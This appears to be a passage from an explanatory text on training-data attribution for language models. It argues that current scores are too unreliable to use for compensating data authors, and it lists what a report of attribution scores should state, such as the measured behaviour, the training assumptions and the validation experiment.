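Current methods are also too unreliable for this use. If a company paid the people who wrote the ten highest-scoring Wikipedia sentences for each fact, about four-fifths of the payments would be for sentences that don't mention both halves of the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in attribution could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame. These errors are more serious than errors in a search for wrong labels, which waste a few seconds of a reviewer's time.

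### What to state when reporting scores

For a one-step score, a justified claim might be: "One more update on this passage, at this learning rate, would make the model slightly more likely to give this answer." The claim "The model gives this answer because of this passage" needs a retraining experiment that removes the passage and its copies. To let readers tell which kind of claim the evidence supports, a report of attribution scores should state:

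- the behaviour measured, such as the loss on a whole response or the logit of one answer
- the change to the data, including whether it affects one example or a group, and what happens to duplicates
- the training process that the score assumes, with its starting point, length, optimiser and any damping
- the model and checkpoint used, and how much of the training data the search covered
- whether the scores estimate the size of an effect or only give a ranking, and what a positive sign means
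- the experiment used to check the scores, with the number of seeds and the variation between them
- the result of a simple alternative on the same task, such as keyword search
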